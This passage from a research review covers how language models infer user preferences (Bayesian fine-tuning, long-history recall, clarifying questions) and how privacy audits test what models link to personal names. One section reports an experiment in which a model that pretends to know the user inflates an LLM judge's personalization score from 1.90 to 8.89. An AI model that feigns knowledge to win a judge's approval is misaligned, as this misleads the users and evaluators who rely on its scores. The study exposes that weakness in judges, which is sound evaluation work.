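| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights, Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
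| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses works better than training on users' true choices, even though the guesses are often wrong. To see how this can happen, suppose the training examples include conversations with Maya and Pavel that are identical up to the point where the user has chosen A and the assistant has to pick from D, E and F. If the examples use true choices, the assistant recommends D to Maya and E to Pavel. Nothing in the conversation so far explains the difference, so one example pushes the model towards D and the other towards E. If the examples use the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, the assistant recommends E both times, and the model can learn the rule that connects this recommendation to what the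 user has already chosen.

With enough examples, a model trained on true choices should also learn that D and E are equally likely at this point. With a limited number, this is harder to learn because those choices depend partly on facts the assistant couldn't have known yet. But limited data may not be the whole explanation, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more examples.

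They tested two other explanations on Gemma. One is that any wrong answers would help, by stopping the model from memorising its examples. But when they replaced 40% of the true choices with random wrong flights, accuracy was 45%, compared with 61% for true choices alone. This would be expected if contradictory examples are the problem, because random errors add more of them.

The other explanation is that the Bayesian Assistant passed on an accurate prior. It started by treating all 624 users as equally likely, which was true in the test. To check this, the researchers generated guesses from two assistants with inaccurate priors. Gemma reached 71% when trained on guesses from the assistant that started with Gemma's own expectations, and 66% when the assistant started with the opposite ones. An accurate prior helped, but training on guesses based on a badly wrong prior still worked better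 than training on the correct answers.

Training also made Gemma more sensitive to how much a choice reveals. If two flights differ only in price, for example, the user's choice between them is direct evidence of their price preference. The untrained model did no better when the choices were more informative, but both trained versions did, especially the one that had learned from guesses.

### Hotels, shopping and real people

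The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance to the centre, price, rating and amenities as the four features. The trained models scored lower on hotels than on flights, but much higher than the untrained models. In the shopping task, the options are real products with written descriptions, and the user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. There are too many possible preferences to build a Bayesian Assistant, so Qiu and colleagues compared the results with models trained directly on shopping, which reached 81% to 84%. The advantage of guesses over true choices was smaller than on hotels, and for Qwen it was not statistically significant.

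The skill therefore carries over to new products and new features. But in every task, the model still sees a few options and is told which one the user chose, and the user's preferences stay fixed. Inferring preferences that people mention in passing during ordinary conversation is a different problem.

The researchers also tested the models on 500 people, who first stated their flight preferences and then made five choices. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Most people want cheap flights, whereas two in five of the simulated users prefer expensive ones. When the researchers limited the simulated users to preferences that real people had stated, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%. The low scores in the original task therefore reflect how well a model learns about unusual travellers, and understate how often it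 would pick the flight an ordinary traveller wants.

With real people, models trained on guesses improved over the rounds and consistently beat models trained on true choices. However, they beat the untrained models only in some model families. People were also hard to predict, with choices that matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time.

This inconsistency is a particular problem for the Bayesian Assistant, which is ideal only for users who behave as it assumes. It did worse with real people than the models that had learned from it. If Maya carelessly picks C, the program permanently rules out that she is Maya and concludes that she is Olga. When the researchers made simulated users choose wrongly between 10% and 60% of the time, the Gemma model trained on guesses also beat the program.

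A program can allow for mistakes, however. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use a standard formula in which a user chooses option j with probability

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₗ)

where the sum runs over all the options. Better options are more likely but never certain, so a careless choice lowers Maya's probability without reducing it to zero.

Arcanjo and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets of real people's choices, on subjects such as transport, cars, beer and credit cards. Six come from surveys with hypothetical options, and one records actual trips in London. For the travel data, they asked Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning turned off, questions such as how much a particular traveller would pay to save an hour. They turned the answers into a prior and updated it with Bayes's rule after each choice. For comparison, they gave Qwen the same person's past choices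 and asked it to predict the next one directly.

Direct prediction was never significantly more accurate than the explicit calculation, and was up to 18 points less accurate. On four of the datasets, the gap widened as the number of choices grew. On the other three, Qwen learned from the choices about as fast as the explicit calculation did. The weakness that Qiu and colleagues found also appears with real data, then, but not on every dataset.

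Qwen mostly contributed general knowledge to the prior about the kind of choice, such as how people trade time against money. On most of the datasets, giving it the person's age, income and circumstances made little difference. London travel was an exception, where personal details, including whether the household had a car, raised accuracy before the first choice from 47% to 62%.

### What the training changed inside the model

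A model could match the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without working anything like it. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of the three versions of Gemma 2 9B from the flight study, one untrained, one trained on true choices, and one trained on guesses. The paper sets four requirements: a model has to act as the ideal assistant would, represent the beliefs that Bayes's rule prescribes, use those beliefs when it makes a recommendation, and turn them into a recommendation as the expected utility formula would.

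On the first requirement, the guess-trained model made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the truth-trained model and close to chance for the untrained one. The guess-trained model's mistakes were also milder. When it was wrong, it gave the ideal assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the truth-trained model. The guess-trained model's uncertainty also followed the ideal assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30.

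For the second requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes to read the ideal assistant's beliefs about each feature from the activations. In both trained models, these beliefs became readable from roughly layers 15 to 25 of Gemma's 42. The error was measured as the divergence between the probe's probability distribution and the ideal assistant's, which is zero if they are identical. For the beliefs held before the last recommendation, the lowest error was 0.25 in the guess-trained model and 0.40 in the truth-trained one. Always giving every weight the same probability would produce an error of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature, and probes on the untrained model did little better. All three models received the same conversations, so the text alone can't explain why the probes worked on the trained models.

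To test whether the models use these beliefs, the researchers replaced them. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the ideal assistant was most confident of a particular preference, such as a preference for short flights. They then blended this average into the model's activations during a new conversation. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change when the ideal assistant's would and otherwise stay the same. The score is the average of the accuracy on these two kinds of cases, so a model whose recommendation never changed would score 0.5. The guess-trained model scored 0.77 and the truth-trained model 0.52. Adding a random change of the same size had almost no effect.

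This comparison somewhat favours the guess-trained model, because the researchers chose the layers and the strength of the change to suit it. The truth-trained model may use its beliefs in a way that this procedure doesn't affect.

The researchers then swapped beliefs between the two models. Receiving the guess-trained model's beliefs raised the truth-trained model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and the reverse swap lowered the guess-trained model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. If the models differed only in the quality of their beliefs, the truth-trained model should have risen to about 0.77. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the guess-trained model also makes better use of its beliefs. Some of the shortfall could also arise because activations from one model may not fit perfectly into the other, even though both started as the same Gemma model.

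The test of the last requirement also supports their conclusion, and it involves no transplant. The researchers calculated recommendations by applying the expected utility formula to the beliefs that the probes had read from each model. For the guess-trained model, these recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant 86% of the time, only 2 points more than the model's own recommendations did. For the truth-trained model, they agreed 78% of the time, 9 points more than the model's own. The truth-trained model had evidently encoded more about the user than it used. Similarly, untrained Gemma's ratings of the user's preferences had been better than its recommendations.

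Even the guess-trained model seems to rely more on gathering evidence from all the rounds at the end than on updating its beliefs after each round, as the program does. Both methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic. But agreement fell from 84% to 68% when the researchers restricted the flow of information so that the model could use only the first method, and to 56% when they forced it to use the second.

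Tsvilodub and colleagues judge that the guess-trained model meets the first two requirements and partly meets the other two, while the truth-trained model meets only the first two and the untrained model meets none. They report similar results for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen 2.5 7B fits this pattern less well, because replacing its beliefs had almost no effect on its recommendations and the expected utility formula improved both trained versions by about the same amount. Training also improved Qwen's recommendations, so a model can learn to act more like the ideal assistant even when there is no clear evidence that it uses its beliefs as that assistant does.

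### Larger models and the value of asking

The models trained in these experiments were all small and open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason before answering, would benefit as much. Such models may also need the training less. In each of the three open families, the larger version did better than the smaller one without this training. *BayesBench* tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that their updates occasionally matched the exact Bayesian answer.

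None of these studies ran the task on a frontier model from late 2026, so the low scores of untrained models are weak evidence of what current assistants can do. A model that can write and run code could solve the task by checking all 624 users against each choice, if it recognised the task's structure. It might not recognise it when someone just wants to book a flight.

The closest test on larger commercial models is in *Value of Information* by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), who studied when a question is worth the user's time. They gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a version of the task with eight features and five past choices, and let the models ask questions before predicting the user's next choice. In their method, the model estimates how much the answer would improve the expected utility of its recommendation, and asks only if the improvement is greater than a penalty for taking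 the user's time. Across their flight, shopping and guessing tasks, this method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They didn't compare the models with an ideal Bayesian assistant, so their results don't show how much the models learned from the choices.

In the example of Maya and Pavel, after the user has chosen A, the best recommendation without a question is E, with an expected utility of −0.45. If the assistant first asks whether the user minds long flights, it can recommend D to Maya, for a utility of −0.3, and E to Pavel, for −0.5. The average is −0.4, so asking raises the expected utility by 0.05. The assistant should ask only if answering lowers the user's utility by less than that.

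## Finding preferences in long conversation histories

In ordinary chats, users often reveal a preference while asking for something else, so its relevance is less obvious than when a traveller picks one of three flights. For example, someone asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in an email to a friend, and the email mentions that loud restaurants wear them out. Three weeks later, the same person asks where to take their parents for dinner. To answer well, the model has to connect the two requests without being told that the email matters.

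Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PERSONAMEM-V2*, tested whether models make such connections, using 1,000 invented users.

### A thousand invented users

Each user began as a short description from PersonaHub, a public collection of fictional characters. GPT-5 expanded the description into a biography, with details such as a job, relationships, beliefs and health problems, and gave the user at least 20 preferences. Some fit the stereotype of such a person, some went against it, and others were neutral. To check these labels, the researchers showed GPT-5 a preference on its own, asked what kind of person would have it, and compared the guess with the user it belonged to.

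GPT-5 then wrote a conversation of two to six turns for each preference. The user usually reveals the preference indirectly, through the text they supply when asking for help with an email, a translation or a social media post. Jiang and colleagues joined each user's conversations into a history of up to 32,000 tokens. They also made a version of up to 128,000 tokens by adding unrelated conversations about code and mathematics.

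At the end of the history, the user asks a question whose best answer depends on one of the earlier preferences. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks from four reasonable answers, only one of which suits this user. In the open-ended format, the model writes its own answer, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether it reflects the preference on record. GPT-5 screened the questions, removing those that a model could answer correctly without the history and those where a supposedly wrong option also suited the user. About 30% of the questions passed every check.

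### Where accuracy drops

The GPT-5 models scored between 40% and 55%, where random guessing would score 25% on multiple choice. (The paper's abstract gives a lower range for frontier models, 37% to 48%.) GPT-5-Chat got 45.6% on multiple choice and 46.2% on open-ended questions. Smaller models that reason before answering, such as GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, did best. Accuracy also depended on the kind of preference:

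| Kind of preference | Average accuracy of all models tested |
|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% |
| Stays the same | 40.1% |
| Changes over time | 35.4% |
| The user's own | 42.1% |
| Someone else's | 17.5% |

Jiang and colleagues interpret the gap between stereotypical and other preferences as a sign that models rely on what is typical of a group. For example, suppose a model finds and uses the relevant remark for 22% of questions about each kind of preference, and guesses the rest. If 25% of its guesses about neutral preferences are right, it scores 22% + 78% × 0.25, or about 42%. Guesses that are right 35% of the time would give the 49% for stereotypical preferences, and guesses that are right 14% of the time would give the 33% for preferences that go against the stereotype. In this example, the model uses the remarks equally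 often for all three kinds, so the whole gap comes from its prior. The 33% is then the best guide to how well models do when only a user's remarks can help them.

The drop is less certain for preferences that change, as when a user asks for vegetarian recipes and later wants high-protein meals after taking up a fitness routine. The drop is about 5 points, but the spread around the lower figure is 10.5 points.

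Models did worst when a preference belonged to someone else, for instance when the user pasted in a message written by another person. They scored 17.5%, which is below chance on multiple choice, so they probably tended to choose the answer that attributed the other person's preferences to the user. The spread is wide here too, at 11.7 points, but the gap is large enough to stand out.

All of these models came out in 2025. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-5 with 50 of the same invented users, and the scores were still low. After more than 20 turns of seeing which replies a user had chosen, GPT-5 correctly predicted the next choice 29% of the time when given the last five turns, and 28% when given the five most similar turns.

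Tracking several hypotheses about the user raised this to 38%. The model writes five hypotheses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. After every choice, it updates the weights with Bayes's rule, much as the Bayesian Assistant does for flights. The probabilities come from the language model's own ratings, so the updates are only as accurate as those ratings.

### A memory written before the question arrives

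Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, on 18,000 similar questions about other invented users. They first trained it on example answers, then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely. The reward depended on picking the right option in multiple-choice questions, while GPT-5-Chat provided it for open-ended ones.

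In one version, the model reads the whole history before answering. In the other, it keeps a written memory of at most 2,048 tokens. The software cuts the history into pieces C₁, C₂ and so on, each up to 5,000 tokens long. The model f reads a piece together with the current memory and writes a new memory,

Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

and after the last piece it answers the question q from the final memory alone, ŷ = f(M_T, q). The model doesn't know q while it writes, so it has to decide which details may matter later. One memory records that the user likes to be outdoors in spring but avoids grassy areas because of a mild pollen allergy.

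| | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, whole history | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, whole history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, written memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |

The written memory is a sixteenth as long as the full history, so each answer takes less computation. The model still has to read the whole history once to write the memory.

The comparison with GPT-5-Chat favours Qwen3-4B, which, unlike GPT-5-Chat, was trained on thousands of questions from the same generator as the test questions. The same judge also scored the open-ended answers in both training and testing, so Qwen3-4B may have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The multiple-choice gains are safer evidence because they don't depend on a judge. They show that training can improve this skill and that a model with 4 billion parameters can learn it.

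Training on multiple choice alone lowered the open-ended score by 13.1 points compared with training on both formats, so choosing a suitable answer evidently takes different skills from writing one.

### From a remark to an answer

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test, RealPref, with 100 invented users and complete examples. One user is a makeup artist who avoids routine gym workouts because they bore her and prefers spontaneous activities, such as dancing at community events.

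She reveals this preference in a different way in each of the test's four versions. In the first, she states it outright. In the second, she mentions it partway through a chat about weekend plans. In the third, she only implies it. She asks for ways to unwind after work, and when the assistant suggests a dance class, among other things, she says she has "never understood how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every single day", that improvised salsa nights are the highlight of her week, and that she gets enough routine at work. In the fourth, the preference emerges over separate chats. She plans to try the gym, mentions zoning out on the treadmill, and later reports that a flash mob was more fun than any gym session.

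Much later, she asks how to stay active in her free time. The options are community dance events, group fitness classes at a nearby gym, a structured daily programme at home, and a weightlifting schedule.

The treadmill remark alone rules out none of these options, because someone who hates treadmills might enjoy lifting weights. Her comment about routine counts against the home programme and the weightlifting schedule and, less strongly, against a class several nights a week. The salsa nights point to the dance events, which is the correct answer. A model that ignored the history would probably suggest a gym or a class, and Guo and colleagues wrote the questions so that default answers like these are likely to be wrong.

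The example also has a flaw, which they acknowledge. Three of the four options are regimented exercise, so the dance events stand out even to a reader who knows nothing about the user.

### Noticing, recalling and applying

A model could answer this question wrongly for three reasons. It may classify the treadmill remark as small talk and miss the preference. It may be able to interpret the remark in a short chat but fail to recall it after a hundred thousand tokens about other things. Or it may recall the remark but not apply it, and recommend a gym because that is the usual advice for people who want to be active.

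Guo and colleagues ran two checks on their data that help to separate these, both using a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In one, the model was given only the conversation that contains the preference, followed directly by the question. In the other, it was given only the question.

| What the model sees | Multiple choice | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Only the relevant chat, preference implied by style | 97.2% | 96.9% |
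| Only the relevant chats, preference spread over several | 95.9% | 95.2% |
| *Random guessing* | *25%* | *50%* |

In the yes-or-no questions, the model sees one option and judges whether it would suit the user. With no history, the model scored close to chance on these questions but more than double chance on multiple choice. So a model that scores 60% on multiple choice may have learned almost nothing about the user, even though that score looks far better than random.

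The short-context scores show that the hints are clear enough to interpret. People who took the same multiple-choice test on 200 items scored 98% and 96%. So when this model answers wrongly after a long history, it is unlikely to be because it can't interpret the remark. But in this test the question comes right after the chat, so the model knows what to look for. A system that writes a memory during the chat has to notice the remark without that help, and could still fail at that step.

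To test recall, the researchers kept the relevant chats and added unrelated ones. Open-ended scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fell at each step as the total length grew from 2,000 tokens to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000. They fell again when the researchers kept the total at 142,000 tokens but moved most of the unrelated chat to the end, between the preference and the question. Scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, also fell at each step up to 142,000 tokens, but moving the unrelated chat made no clear difference to them.

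Small models can become much less accurate as the history gets longer. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on PersonaMem, which tests mostly stated preferences. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters that read the full history scored 42% at 32,000 tokens and 21% at 128,000. With a trained written memory, the scores were 73% and 62%.

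Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, saw no significant gain when they cut their histories from 128,000 tokens to 32,000, and they concluded that the bottleneck was reasoning rather than memory. The results may be compatible, because the material they removed was code and mathematics, which is easy to tell apart from talk about someone's life. The remaining 32,000 tokens still contained all the user's other preferences, which are more likely to be confused with the right one. Cutting the history to the single relevant chat, as Guo and colleagues did, would show how much of the error remains.

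The best evidence about how models apply preferences comes from a test in which Guo and colleagues added one sentence just before the question, telling the models to recall the user's preferences and follow them. The reminder contained no information about the user, but it improved the answers, most clearly when the models had to extend a preference to a new subject. For example, a user who refuses classic restaurants and chain hotels probably won't want a formulaic blockbuster either. With the reminder, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four other models scored higher on these harder questions than they had on the original preferences without it. Evidently, they could infer much more than they had been using. The reminder also helped GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, but the extended preferences remained harder for them.

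Another experiment compared two ways for a system to use old remarks. One common method searches the history for the passages most similar to the new question. The other uses software that writes notes about the user, as some chatbots do. For preferences that users had stated directly, the answers scored 4.45 out of 5 for awareness of the preference with search and 4.48 with notes. For preferences spread over several chats, they scored 3.70 with search and 4.29 with notes. A search for text about staying active can easily miss a story about a flash mob, whereas a note can record what the story implied.

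On the yes-or-no questions with 37,000 tokens of history, GPT-5 mini was right 82% of the time and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro 68%, so newer models aren't always better at this task. These figures come from repeated runs on 30% of the items.

### Asking instead of searching

An assistant can also learn a user's preferences by asking. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests this with GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two models with about 7 billion parameters. Each model starts with a request and no conversation history. GPT-4o plays the user, who has one to three hidden preferences, answers truthfully and volunteers nothing. The assistant asks one question per turn, for up to ten turns, and writes a full answer to the original request after each reply. The conversation ends as soon as a judge, also GPT-4o, decides that an answer satisfies every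 hidden preference.

Success depended heavily on the subject. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. In most settings, they needed fewer than six questions on average.

In one example, a user who avoids spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, then about formal or casual places, and found the preference with its third question, about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5 7B followed up on the user's interest in Indian food with questions about regions, local dishes and festivals, and did not ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Broad questions are better early on because each answer can rule out many possibilities, as in Twenty Questions, which the models also played in the study.

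Models that learned a user's preference by asking didn't always give a good answer. Their most common errors were neglecting or contradicting the preference later in the conversation and applying it only in part.

These success rates alone don't show how much asking helps, because a generic answer will sometimes satisfy a preference by luck and the assistant gets up to ten attempts. A comparison within the study better shows the benefit of more information. In a summarizing task, the researchers let the simulated user see a draft at each turn and either comment on it or answer the question. This raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 80% to 100% for news articles, from 71% to 98% for Wikipedia articles and from 64% to 100% for patents. People often find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to list their preferences in advance, so showing one may be a good way to find out what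 they want. But the simulated user had exact preferences and always replied, which may not be true of real users.

### Judges that reward the look of personalization

An LLM judge can mistake other qualities for personalization. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) showed this in *APM* with answers to 100 ordinary prompts. The models that wrote the answers had no information about a user, but in one condition they were instructed to write as if they knew the user well. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, rated each answer from 1 to 10.

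| Source of the answers | General quality | Personalization, judge has no profile | Personalization, judge has a random profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, pretending to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 |

The larger model scored higher on personalization than the smaller one although neither had personalized anything, so the judge was giving credit for better writing. The judge rated answers as worse when they pretended to know the user, but their personalization score still rose from 1.90 to 8.89. Pretending raised the score much less when the judge had a user profile to compare against. The judges in PersonaMem-v2 and RealPref check for a specific preference, which should make them even harder to fool, but the experiment didn't test such judges.

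Spohn and colleagues designed a benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping, in which such biases cancel out. A list **a** records the traits a simulated user shows in their writing, such as enthusiasm, with +1 for a trait, −1 for its opposite and 0 if neither applies. A random table **C** turns traits into preferences about the style of answers:

**p** = **C a**

If J(y) is the judge's list of ratings of an answer y, one for each style, the answer's score is

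r = Σⱼ pⱼ Jⱼ(y)

The researchers draw a new table for each run, and every entry is as likely to be negative as positive.

Suppose that enthusiastic users want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in the next, so the judge's persuasiveness rating counts negatively in the second run. A model that ignores the user writes the same answer both times. If the judge rates it 8, the scores are +8 and −8, which average zero. If the judge overrates persuasiveness and gives it 9, the scores are +9 and −9, which also average zero. A model that has learned each run's rule writes a persuasive answer in the first run, rated 8, and a plain one in the second, rated 3. Its scores are +8 and −3, which average 2.5.

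The general proof assumes that the entries of **C** average zero and that **C** is independent of the user's traits, the prompt and the answer. Stereotypes don't help either, because the link between traits and preferences has no meaning.

The best method trained a small classifier on feedback from 4,000 simulated users. The classifier predicted a new user's preferred style from two of their prompts, and the language model was then instructed to write in that style. With Qwen3.5 27B, the personalized answer scored higher than the ordinary one for 64% of users, excluding ties, a ratio of 1.79 higher scores to each lower one. When the instruction named the user's true main preference, the personalized answer scored higher for 74%, a ratio of 2.88. When the classifier read four prompts instead of two, its ratio rose to 2.21, so too little evidence accounted for much of the shortfall.

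The benchmark has a clean baseline because it leaves out real-life links between how people write and what they prefer. People who write tersely may well want terse answers, and an assistant that assumed so would please some of them, but it would score zero on average here. A user's messages also reveal only the user's traits. The assistant has to learn from other users' feedback which preferences go with those traits, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how well a chatbot learns one person's tastes from that person's own remarks.

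### Checking the guesses with people

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* uses real conversations and human judgments at each stage. The researchers took English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and grouped them by internet address, which usually corresponds to one person. The full dataset contains 550 conversations from 50 users. Hired annotators judged the attributes a model had inferred, their relevance to a new question, and whether using them improved the answer.

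For the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B extracted attributes from the chats of 47 of the real users and 30 users in three synthetic datasets. Three annotators accepted, doubted or rejected each of the 1,983 attributes. They doubted or rejected a larger share of those from real conversations, by 22 percentage points. Synthetic users are written to reveal preferences, while most of what real people type has no such purpose.

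Just over half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". In another 16%, the model had mistaken details of a task for facts about the user, such as concluding that a user had five years of marketing experience because a made-up cover letter mentioned it. A similar error produced the 17.5% in PersonaMem-v2, where models had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's.

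Many of these errors were fixable. The researchers trained a small classifier on the annotations to flag weak attributes, and had the extraction model revise or drop them. In a trial with 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

In the second stage, annotators and five models judged, for 3,969 pairs of an attribute and a question, whether the attribute should affect the answer. Each annotator said yes to about 20% of the pairs, while the models said yes to between 40% and 60%. The models agreed with one another more (an average kappa of 0.60) than the annotators did (0.43), but agreement between models and people was only 0.30. So when several LLM judges agree, they may just share a bias. GPT-5.4 found 82% of the attributes that most annotators considered relevant, but they considered two thirds of the attributes it selected irrelevant. Claude Sonnet 4.6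 did slightly better on both measures.

Training on the human judgments made Qwen3-4B much more selective. Before training, it selected the fact that a user is creative as relevant to a simple factual question. Afterwards, its reasoning was that the attribute shouldn't change the answer. People agreed with 61% of its selections, up from 27%, but it found only 67% of the relevant attributes, down from 94%.

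In the last stage, the models wrote one set of answers without user attributes and another using only attributes that most annotators had judged relevant. Annotators compared the two on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference. They rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. On average, personalization slightly improved the answers of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made those of Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B worse. Since the attributes had been judged relevant, the problem was how the models applied them.

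When acting as judges, all five models rated the personalized answers higher than people did. Several of the open models favoured answers that explicitly mentioned a user's attribute, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions changed people's ratings by only 0.03 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also differed from people, lowering its rating by 0.39 points when an answer did this.

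In RealPref, Guo and colleagues score awareness of a preference separately from how well the suggestions fit it, and every awareness score above the lowest requires the answer to mention the preference. An assistant that recommended dance events to the makeup artist without explaining why would lose points for an omission that people in the other study hardly cared about. The fit scores are therefore a better measure of whether the answer suits the user.

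The human ratings have limits too. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33, compared with about 0.37 between the strongest LLM judges and the human ratings. The questions came from a separate collection rather than from the users, and many may have had little to gain from a personal answer. The annotators were also strangers to the users. Someone who can't bear loud restaurants would probably notice a recommendation for a quiet one more readily than three annotators who had only read about that preference.

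## What models associate with a private person's name

A name gives a model very little information about its user compared with a long chat history. If someone types only a full name and asks who the person is, a model without web search has to rely on information about the person from its training text or guess from what the name suggests.

### How a fact attaches to a name

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, writes a personal fact as a triple of a person, a property and a value, such as the invented example (Marta Lopes, place of birth, Braga). If the training text contains "Marta Lopes was born in Braga", training adjusts the parameters so that "Braga" becomes slightly more likely after "Marta Lopes was born in". When hundreds of pages repeat the fact in different wordings, the adjustments add up, and the model can also complete "Marta Lopes's birthplace is".

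A single mention has much less effect, because learning the fact about Marta improves the model's predictions on only one sentence. What the model learns from other people's pages can outweigh it, including the general rule that people with Portuguese names often come from Lisbon or Porto, which helps with thousands of sentences. Models can still retain a rare fact, though, because they sometimes memorize unusual strings word for word.

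Shared names cause a different problem. Suppose the training text has 80 sentences about a Marta Lopes from Lisbon and 20 about one from Braga. If a model is given only the name, its best prediction is Lisbon with 80% probability and Braga with 20%. It will usually give the woman from Braga the wrong answer, even if it has retained all 100 sentences, because the name alone doesn't distinguish her from the woman from Lisbon.

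### Ranking a true fact against false ones

Staufer tested 15 open models on 200 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half of these people had a large web presence and half had a small one. The test covered occupation, languages, place of birth, sex and citizenship, with 11 wordings for each fact.

The models didn't have to answer questions. The test puts the true value and 100 values taken from other people into the same sentence, then measures how improbable the model makes each version. The measure is the negative log-likelihood,

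NLL(h, v) = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the sentence, and a lower number means a more likely sentence. Each value then gets the score

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − avg[NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

Here h₀ is an unnamed "this person", and h̃ stands for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" or "Jane Eod" for Jane Doe. The first bracket measures how much the name raises the value's probability, and the second measures how much the scrambled names raise it. NLL(h₀, v) appears in both brackets and cancels, so the score measures how much more likely the value is with the real name than with the scrambled ones.

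A model succeeds on a wording if it gives the true value the highest score, which would happen about 1% of the time if all the values were equally plausible. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 38.8% of wordings for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known. Every model did better on the well-known people. For the lesser-known people, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, succeeded on 4% of wordings, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama succeeded on 19%.

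The rates depended heavily on wording. If success on any one of the 11 wordings counts, Llama 3.1 8B's rate for the well-known people rises above 80%. Adding up to four true facts about the person lowered the rates in every model, even though such facts should help distinguish people who share a name. Staufer attributes this to the extra facts making more continuations plausible. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so the rates would presumably be lower still for someone with no public profile.

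### Auditing a chatbot from outside

Staufer's method needs the probability of a sentence the tester wrote. Commercial chat models typically give probabilities only for text they generate, and some give none. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) therefore introduces LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), a tool that works from the models' replies.

Users enter their full name, choose three of 50 features, and type in the true values. If Marta Lopes has blue eyes, the tool sends the model "Marta Lopes's eye color is bl" and tells it to output only the corrected last word. It does this in five wordings, then repeats each wording with 20 random pairs of letters in place of "bl", for a total of 105 requests.

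The tool ranks each answer v by

0.95 × c(v)/c_max + 0.05 × p(v)

where c(v) is the number of requests that produced v, c_max is the count for the most common answer, and p(v) is the average probability the model gave v, minus the probability it gives v when the word "Person" replaces the name. Frequency therefore decides almost everything. A separate confidence score, from 0 to 1, shows how strongly the answers concentrate on one value. For models that reveal no probabilities, each answer counts as one vote, unless the model gives the same answer for "Person".

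Staufer and Morehouse first ran the audit on three small open models (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B) and five commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere Command A). For each feature they used 100 famous people, and they made up 100 names for comparison. Confidence was higher for famous people than for invented names, most clearly in Ministral, where it fell to nearly zero for the invented ones. Grok-3 had the best F1 score, 0.54, and Ministral the worst, 0.16.

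In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) treat this separation as validation of the method, but it may partly reflect the hints. The requests about famous people included the first letters of true answers, while invented people have no true answers, so the fragments for their names were presumably all random. Answers converge more easily when some fragments point to the same word.

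### What ordinary people found

The audit then tested only GPT-4o, with 303 residents of 19 EU countries, 105 of whom used AI daily. The participants judged 45% of its top answers correct. They judged at least 60% correct on 11 features, which come first in this table. The figures for famous people are the share of GPT-4o's selected answers that matched a recorded value, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

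| Feature | Famous people | EU residents | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|
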